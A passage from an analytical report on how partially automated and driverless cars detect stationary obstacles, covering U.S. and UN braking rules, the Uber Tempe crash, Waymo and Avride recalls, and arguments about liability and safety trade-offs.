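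In January 2025, the carmakers asked the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the standard (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, *Petition for Review*, 2025). Three days later, the Trump administration took office and told agencies to consider delaying rules that had not yet taken effect. The Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, asked the court to put the case on hold while the department reviewed the standard, and the court agreed at the end of February. Harris and colleagues report that the case was still on hold as of April 2026.

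On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031, and small manufacturers until September 2032, to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate. This is still a proposal, although the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it look like a final decision. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment, and September 2029 remains the legal deadline until NHTSA adopts the change.

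The proposal keeps the 2024 test speeds but clarifies how far a test may deviate from them and adds a way to check that a car detects its own malfunctions. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and on whether the requirements are practicable, the points the carmakers raised, so further changes are possible.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, explained the delay by saying that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". In early NCAP tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Two years earlier, the agency had cited rapid progress as proof that 2029 was achievable. The two statements are compatible, because the earlier figures came from a 43 mph test and the new ones include harder conditions. But the two Fords also failed at high speed and in low light, so the delay would postpone the improvement where drivers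 most need it.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) opposes giving carmakers more time to meet the automatic emergency braking standard. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group calling the extension "an unnecessary delay". The group finds it hard to understand while the Department of Transportation is hurrying to put driverless cars on the road, since those also rely on automatic braking. NHTSA originally estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

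### Two UN regulations, two answers

The United States lets carmakers certify their own cars and checks them afterwards. The European Union, Britain, Japan and many other countries use regulations written by a United Nations forum, and an authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale. Two of these regulations cover cars that control their steering and speed at the same time, and they set very different requirements for responding to a stopped vehicle.

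UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers "automated lane keeping systems". These are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads, not lane assist, despite the name. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h (37 mph), and since 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h (81 mph).

The system must be able to stop behind "a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane of travel" at every speed up to its maximum. The regulation also sets a minimum detection range for the sensors, which is 46 m for a system limited to 60 km/h and 150 m for one that drives at 130 km/h. A car at 130 km/h that starts braking after half a second needs about 148 m to stop at 5 m/s², so the 150 m range allows it to stop without braking at full force. A manufacturer whose sensors can't detect that far must limit the system to a lower top speed.

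UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems", which are partial automation. Much of it is about keeping the driver engaged and informed. The car has to detect and respond to its surroundings as far as its declared functions and limits require, but the regulation does not guarantee that it will stop for whatever is standing in its lane at every speed it can reach. The manufacturer has to document the system's limits and explain them to drivers.

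A cruise control that does not respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph could not meet Regulation 157 at motorway speed. Under Regulation 171, the manufacturer would have to justify a similar limit to the approval authority and disclose it to the driver.

Cars in the European Union also need emergency braking, which UN Regulation 152 covers. The braking must work at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, but it has to prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle only up to about 40 km/h (25 mph). FMVSS 127 will require a car to stop by itself at twice that speed. Once in force, the American standard will therefore be much stricter than European law about emergency braking, although European law is stricter about cars that drive themselves.

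China may go further on partial automation. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft of a mandatory national standard for "combined driver assistance", planned to take effect in 2027. The draft included track tests with obstacles ahead, road tests, and requirements for monitoring the driver. American law requires no obstacle test for partial automation itself, as distinct from the car's emergency brake.

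### What American law leaves out

FMVSS 127 applies to cars with or without partial automation. NHTSA may run the tests with adaptive cruise control on, at any setting, so the emergency brake has to work while the cruise control is operating. But the standard doesn't require the cruise control itself to slow for a stopped vehicle. Ford could keep its 65 mph rule and let drivers go hands-free at 80 mph, as long as the emergency brake acted before an impact.

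The United States has no federal standard for what partial automation must detect, or for the roads and speeds at which carmakers may offer it. The federal brake standard for light vehicles, FMVSS 135, sets the distance within which the brakes must be able to stop a car. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed adapting it to vehicles without a brake pedal. According to the law firm Covington (2026), NHTSA noted that the standard does not cover whether the brakes are "actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario", which it called a separate question about the automated driving system. A driverless taxi could therefore meet the brake standard even if its software never braked for a parked lorry.

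NHTSA can still act against a car that misses obstacles by treating the failure as a safety defect. In May 2026, it opened an investigation into Avride, a company that tests automated cars in Texas, over crashes that involved changing lanes, responding to other vehicles and "responding to stationary objects partially obstructing the lane ahead", as quoted by Covington. Because Avride's cars have automated driving systems, NHTSA can directly examine whether the software is competent to drive. With Autopilot, where a human was supposed to be watching, it built its case mainly on driver engagement.

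Defect investigations can consider any kind of obstacle, including a fire engine at an angle, which no standard test uses. But they usually begin after people have crashed. Carmakers also can't know in advance what NHTSA will consider good enough, whereas a test specifies the speed and the target.

More may change for automated driving systems than for partial automation. NHTSA plans to ask the public how to assess what these systems can do, with the aim of developing repeatable tests. In June 2026, the UN forum approved, with American support, a global regulation on automated driving. The regulation has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA completes its own rulemaking, which could take years.

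### What the NTSB recommended

After the two Ford crashes, the NTSB issued six recommendations in April to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford, and asked for replies within 90 days (NTSB, 2026). Four of the recommendations concern driver monitoring, data recording and crash notification.

The other two recommendations deal more directly with how the car responds to an obstacle. The NTSB asked Ford to make BlueCruise in new vehicles work only when emergency braking is on, and to reduce how far its speed management lets drivers exceed the speed limit. Both changes look fairly easy, since the car already has the features.

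The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including "maximum operational speeds for automation systems based on overall system capabilities". If the department counted stopping for stationary vehicles among those capabilities, a carmaker following the guidelines would have to improve detection or limit hands-free driving to speeds at which the car could reliably stop for one. Regulation 157 similarly links speed to sensor range, but the guidelines would not be binding.

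None of the six recommendations includes a minimum requirement for detecting stopped vehicles. NTSB may have thought FMVSS 127 already covered this, since it describes the standard as addressing both crashes. That seems overconfident, given what the standard's text requires in the dark above 62 mph.

According to Covington, NHTSA had not yet responded as of mid-2026. Earlier recommendations have had mixed results. In 2017, after the fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define what data automated cars should record and NHTSA to use that definition for new vehicles. Nine years later, the NTSB closed both requests as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and replaced them with a new one.

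## Why is missing a stationary obstacle judged unacceptable, and can it be excused?

A car can do well in today's braking tests and still drive into a broken-down lorry at motorway speed. Few people would accept the test results as an excuse for the crash. A theory from aviation psychology about what a person controlling a moving vehicle has to know makes that reaction easier to assess.

### Perceive, understand, foresee

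In 1988 Mica Endsley, an engineer who worked on military aviation, divided situational awareness into three levels. *Perception* is noticing nearby things, *comprehension* is understanding what they mean for the task, and *projection* is foreseeing what they will do next. These levels are unrelated to SAE's levels of automation. In their research review *State-of-Science*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues describe Endsley's model as the field's dominant but much disputed theory.

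*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to driving software. Perception covers detecting and tracking objects and registering the weather and time of day. Comprehension interprets the list of objects as a situation. Projection predicts where other road users will go and how likely a collision is.

Ullrich and colleagues compare two roads with the same amount of free space ahead. On a motorway with a queue in the right lane, the car can reasonably use that space. Outside a school at closing time, with a school bus waiting, it should slow down because children may step out from between parked cars. The perceived free space is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comprehension. Ullrich and colleagues think human drivers are still better at this.

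A lorry standing in the lane is far easier for a driving system to handle than a pedestrian at the kerb, because the system doesn't have to predict what anyone intends to do. The lorry might drive off, but the safe assumption is that it will stay where it is. The system then only has to detect that the lorry is solid and in the car's path.

If the software never registers the lorry, it can't include the lorry in comprehension or projection. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* describes each level as dependent on those below it. A car could predict the path of every moving vehicle in sight and still plan a path that runs through the lorry.

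This makes a stationary obstacle the basic case, but not an easy one for a machine, as the trouble with bridges and radar echoes shows. Missing one doesn't prove that a system is generally incompetent, though people tend to think it does because they find such obstacles so easy to see. A person who couldn't see a lorry straight ahead would miss most other things too, but Ford's cruise control could fail to respond to a stopped car at 75 mph and still follow moving traffic well. The case against missing the lorry therefore has to rest on the result, a crash at full speed.

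The levels also influence one another. Ullrich and colleagues describe newer software that uses its analysis of a situation to decide what to look for in its sensor data, which saves computing time. According to Stanton and colleagues, Endsley never meant the model to be a one-way sequence. But a wrong expectation can hide an object. Ford's 65 mph rule works like an expectation that anything standing still near a motorway is probably a sign or a bridge.

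### Can software be aware of anything?

Some researchers distrust words such as "awareness" even when they are applied to people. *Human factors and folk models* criticizes "complacency", another popular explanation for accidents with automation. It argues that such terms replace one label with another without splitting the problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute them, and that people stretch them to situations they don't fit. Blaming a crash on a car's lack of awareness could have the same problem, because an investigator who infers that lack only from the crash hasn't explained why the crash happened.

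Another objection to saying that software has awareness is that the word suggests a mind. Stanton and colleagues write that models like Endsley's assume, among other things, that awareness is in the heads of human operators. They report that the idea of technology having it too is particularly controversial. Flach (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, questions the premise that mind and situation are separate, and treats them as one interacting system.

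Engineers can reply that by "awareness" they mean a function, not an experience. *AI Awareness (2025)* rates autonomous vehicles "High" on situational awareness but "No" on self-awareness, though "High" seems generous given the crashes. In this functional sense, investigators can check each level of situational awareness in the data: whether the software registered an object, placed it in the car's path, and predicted where it would go. The Ford's failure to register the Elantra in Philadelphia was therefore a failure of perception.

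Stanton and colleagues also object that Endsley's approach assumes a single true situation to compare awareness with, which many complicated tasks don't have. This criticism applies only weakly here, because a stopped car is either in the lane or it isn't.

The review favors looking for awareness across a whole system of people and machines. In the loss of Air France flight 447, ice blocked all three airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, but the crew did not understand why. This approach suits partial automation because the driver and the car share the work. In Philadelphia, neither the driver nor the software seems to have registered the Elantra in time. One definition in the review also allows for good performance with minimal awareness when automation is flying the aircraft. A car can likewise perform well with minimal awareness for hours on a clear motorway, but not once something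 is standing in the lane.

### Detected for 5.6 seconds in Tempe

A driving system can also fail after it registers an object. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator was at the wheel. In its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB reconstructed how the software had classified her.

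| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and other object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
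| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software estimated an object's movement from its earlier positions. But whenever it changed the object's classification, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new. It could not calculate speed from a single position, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as standing still in another lane when she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing the road where there was no crossing.

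At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still about 50 m away, and a car at 45 mph can stop in about 35 m. Uber's software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back its response for one second, a delay that Uber had added to cope with false alarms, and the car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph. When Uber's system was driving, it also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking.

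Radar and lidar had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, so the system failed mainly at comprehension and projection. The same fault would have done much less harm if the object had been a lorry parked in the car's lane. Discarding the lorry's earlier positions would not have mattered, because they were all the same, and the software's fallback assumption that the object was stationary would have been correct.

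### The distance a driver can see to be clear

Traffic law had a version of this standard long before cars had sensors. Ohio forbids driving too fast to stop within the "assured clear distance ahead". Germany's traffic code has a similar rule, and under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear.

In *Pond v. Leslein* (1995), the Ohio Supreme Court set out when a driver who hits something has broken the rule. The object must have been ahead in the driver's path, stationary or moving in the same direction, and reasonably discernible, and it must not have appeared suddenly. A broken-down lorry on a straight road in daylight meets all these conditions, but a vehicle that a lane change reveals at the last moment might not.

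The rule sets a maximum speed for any distance the driver can see:

maximum speed = deceleration × (√(delay² + 2 × clear distance ÷ deceleration) − delay)

Suppose dipped headlights show a driver an unlit car 55 m away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², the highest speed at which they can stop in time is 20 m/s, or 45 mph. Many people drive much faster on dark motorways. German law partly accepts this by allowing autobahn drivers to go too fast to stop within the range of their dipped headlights if, for instance, they can clearly see the tail lights of the vehicle ahead and keep a sufficient distance from it.

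A machine's safe speed depends on how far away it can reliably recognise an obstacle. If that distance is only 42 m and the car starts braking after half a second, it can stop in time from at most 50 mph. At 80 mph it would need another 56 m, so a carmaker that lets the car drive itself at that speed is relying on the human to notice the obstacle sooner. An automated driving system can't rely on a human in this way, which is why UN Regulation 157 ties its top speed to the range of its sensors.

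### Waymo's gates, chains and a pole

Driverless taxis show how regulators treat a missed obstacle when there is no driver to consider. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, after 22 reports of collisions and other unexpected behaviour. The agency wrote in its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". It listed gates, chains and parked vehicles among the things Waymo's cars had hit.

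In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the agency had asked about seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more with similar barriers during 2024. Nobody was hurt. Waymo attributed the collisions only to "the manner in which the object was detected" or the way the system responded, so it is unclear how many of the 16 barriers the software detected.

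A thin chain is hard for a lidar to detect. If the lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 7 cm apart at 20 m, so the chain can hang between them. That excuse does not apply to a utility pole. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden one in an alley as it pulled over at low speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the software had given the pole "a low damage score". It had apparently detected the pole but underestimated how much harm hitting it would do. Some such score is presumably necessary to keep the car from braking for harmless objects like plastic bags. The map also lacked a hard road edge that would have kept the car away from the pole. Waymo corrected both the software and the map in all 672 cars.

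The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA cited these two recalls when it closed its investigation in July 2025. The agency had counted 109 crash reports by then, including one with an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Waymo's remedies changed how its cars handle obstacles, whereas Tesla's Autopilot recall dealt with how drivers use the system.

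Later recalls involve less clearly defined obstacles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure.

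Driverless cars hit different things from the Fords and Teslas. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted the crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. In 106 of them, the front of a car with no safety driver hit something and no other driver was involved. Only three of these crashes were with parked vehicles. Fallen debris accounted for 17 per cent, speed bumps and other impacts to the underside for 13 per cent, chains, cables and ropes for 12 per cent, and gate arms for 10 per cent. Espeland counted rear-end collisions separately and makes no claims about safety, but these cars seem to have had much more trouble with thin, low or unusual things than with parked cars.

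### Avride's test operators

Avride, whose cars carry passengers in Dallas through Uber's app, is a less clear case because each car had an operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation on 6 May, covers 16 crashes with one alleged minor injury. Videos showed cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped ones, and hitting stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. NHTSA wrote that the crashes may indicate "insufficient competence". Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes one of these crashes, from December 2025, in which a car doing 17 mph scraped along a dumpster on the right side of a Dallas street just before noon.

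In August 2026 Avride recalled the software of 223 cars, but only for veering or merging into neighbouring lanes without leaving enough room. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) mentions no remedy for stationary objects. Avride stated that the sideways movements could come with too little warning for the operator to prevent a crash. Avride had finished the main software updates on 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened.

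That explanation would not fit a dumpster, which the operator could presumably see from some way off. But the operator still has to guess whether the car will steer around it, and by the time it clearly won't, it may be too late to avoid a collision. Safety drivers, whose job is to supervise the car and who are usually trained for it, also fail to catch every miss. Espeland counted 14 frontal impacts with stationary or other objects in which a safety driver was present and the system was still driving.

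### Can the driver take the blame?

Courts often hold the person behind the wheel responsible. Uber's operator in Tempe, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. In the Key Largo case, the jury put two thirds of the blame on the Tesla's driver.

The defence holds for lane keeping and lane departure warning because the driver is steering all the time and keeps steering if the feature misses a faded line. The defence is weaker for lane centring, which takes over the steering, although the driver can usually feel or see the car drift.

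For partial automation, the defence establishes that the driver was at fault, but it doesn't clear the designer, because drivers predictably come to rely on a system that nearly always works. Even an attentive driver has little time to intervene. At 70 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 108 m to stop. If the cruise control normally begins to brake gently at 179 m, the driver has 71 m, or 2.3 seconds, in which to notice that it hasn't. Automatic emergency braking may not start until about 77 m, so a driver who waits to see whether it will act has waited too long. The only safe policy is to brake first every time, as if the car had no such feature.

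The defence also applies only between the driver and the manufacturer, because the people in the stopped car did not agree to anything. It fails completely for a driverless taxi, which has no driver.

### Is false braking a good enough reason?

The carmakers' best technical argument is that a system that braked for every uncertain sensor reading would cause crashes of its own. Because real obstacles are so rare, even a very accurate system will sometimes brake when nothing is there, so nobody can reasonably demand that a car never miss an obstacle.

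But the trade-off between missed obstacles and false braking is fixed only for a given speed and set of sensors, and the manufacturer chooses both. At a lower speed, the car can wait for better evidence before braking. It can also match its braking to the strength of the evidence. If it slows at 1 m/s² for two seconds while it checks an uncertain echo, it loses about 4.5 mph, and any hard stop that follows is nearly 8 m shorter. If the echo turns out to be a bridge, the drivers behind will hardly notice the slowdown.

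So the defence can excuse a threshold that sometimes misses an obstacle, but not the decision to offer hands-free driving at speeds where the designers expect the car to miss stopped vehicles in the dark.

Lane assist can handle uncertainty more simply. If its camera can't detect the lines reliably, it can switch off and return the steering to the driver, which is fairly harmless as long as the driver notices. An automated driving system can't hand control to anyone in the car, but it can slow down, stop or ask remote staff for help. The false-braking argument therefore also applies to it, but with less force, since most driverless taxi trips are in cities, where a cautious stop does less harm than it would on a motorway.

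### Don't people hit stopped vehicles too?

Human drivers often hit stopped vehicles. Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007), in *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*, estimated that 975,000 American crashes in 2004 involved a stopped vehicle ahead. This was the most common scenario, accounting for 16 per cent of all police-reported crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles that year, so there was about one such crash for every 3 million miles. Most were probably minor collisions in queues and at junctions. Spicer and colleagues (2021) estimated that crashes involving broken-down vehicles number about 72,000 a year in the United States and kill 566 people.

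In Espeland's data, driverless cars were the vehicle struck in 234 of 242 sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, and in 163 of 168 backing crashes. About three quarters of the cars struck in the sideswipes were stopped, parked or picking up passengers. Some of the sideswipes happened because a passenger opened a door into traffic.

No comparable rate exists for partial automation, because carmakers don't publish how many stopped vehicles their cars approach and how many they hit. The driverless figures can't be compared directly with those for human drivers either, because companies have to report minor contacts with objects such as chains and speed bumps, which human drivers hardly ever report to the police.

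Even with good rates, comparing the systems with human drivers would prove less than it seems to. A person who drives into a parked lorry in Ohio has broken the law, and it is no defence that other people do it too. Human failures also mostly happen one at a time, because a driver was drunk or reading a message, while a software fault can make every car running that software miss the same kind of obstacle. But engineers can correct that fault in every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. Waymo updated its whole fleet for gates and chains in seven weeks.

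The right comparison also depends on the system. A driverless taxi should be compared with a human driver, and a much lower crash rate is a strong argument for allowing it on the road. Partial automation should be compared with the same driver in the same car, with automated steering and cruise control off and emergency braking on, so the failures of drunk or distracted people in older cars are not relevant. Lane assist should be compared with a driver who gets no help staying in the lane. Its occasional lapses usually leave the driver no worse off than having no help, provided they keep steering.

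### Does the system prevent more crashes than it causes?

The answer varies greatly by feature. In studies from 2017 and 2018, IIHS researcher Cicchino compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without warning and braking features. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers share data with NHTSA, published a much larger study of emergency braking in 2025. IIHS examined partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars in 2024. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June of that year.

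| Feature | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | Cicchino, 2018 | 11% fewer single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes |
| Forward collision warning with emergency braking | Cicchino, 2017 | 50% fewer rear-end crashes |
| Emergency braking | PARTS, 2025 | 49% fewer rear-end crashes |
| Partial automation | IIHS, 2024 | No convincing evidence of fewer crashes |
| Driverless taxis | Waymo, 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers |

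Emergency braking misses some stopped vehicles, especially at high speed and in the dark, but it is easy to defend because it prevents about half of all rear-end crashes and the driver still does all the ordinary driving. The case for lane departure warning is weaker.

Carmakers can't use these results to defend partial automation, because emergency braking is a separate feature that buyers would get without BlueCruise or Autopilot. IIHS found neither a convincing benefit nor harm from adding automated steering and cruise control. The systems may have prevented enough crashes elsewhere to offset the deaths in San Antonio and Philadelphia, or the deaths and prevented crashes may both be too few to show up in the data.

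Waymo's figure is by far the strongest, even though it is the company's own. It covers injury crashes of every kind, so it doesn't show how well the cars avoid stationary obstacles. Waymo's cars also haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths. American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so average driving would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles. Most of Waymo's miles were on city streets, so the figure is weaker evidence about motorways, where a stopped lorry is most dangerous.

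A good overall record doesn't excuse a particular fault that the maker can fix. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags have saved more than 50,000 lives in the United States. It still had manufacturers recall about 67 million Takata airbag inflators after some exploded and killed more than two dozen people there. The agency responded similarly when Waymo's cars hit chains and gates, although nobody had been hurt.

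The opposite mistake is to keep a safer system off the road until it stops missing things. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled the introduction of automated cars under many assumptions. Under most of these, allowing the cars when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. This is a good argument for subjecting Waymo to recalls and restrictions on particular roads instead of a general ban.

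The argument that delay would lose lives is much weaker for partial automation, which has not been proven to save any. Its main demonstrated benefit is making long drives less tiring for the buyer, while people in stopped cars bear part of the risk and get nothing in return.
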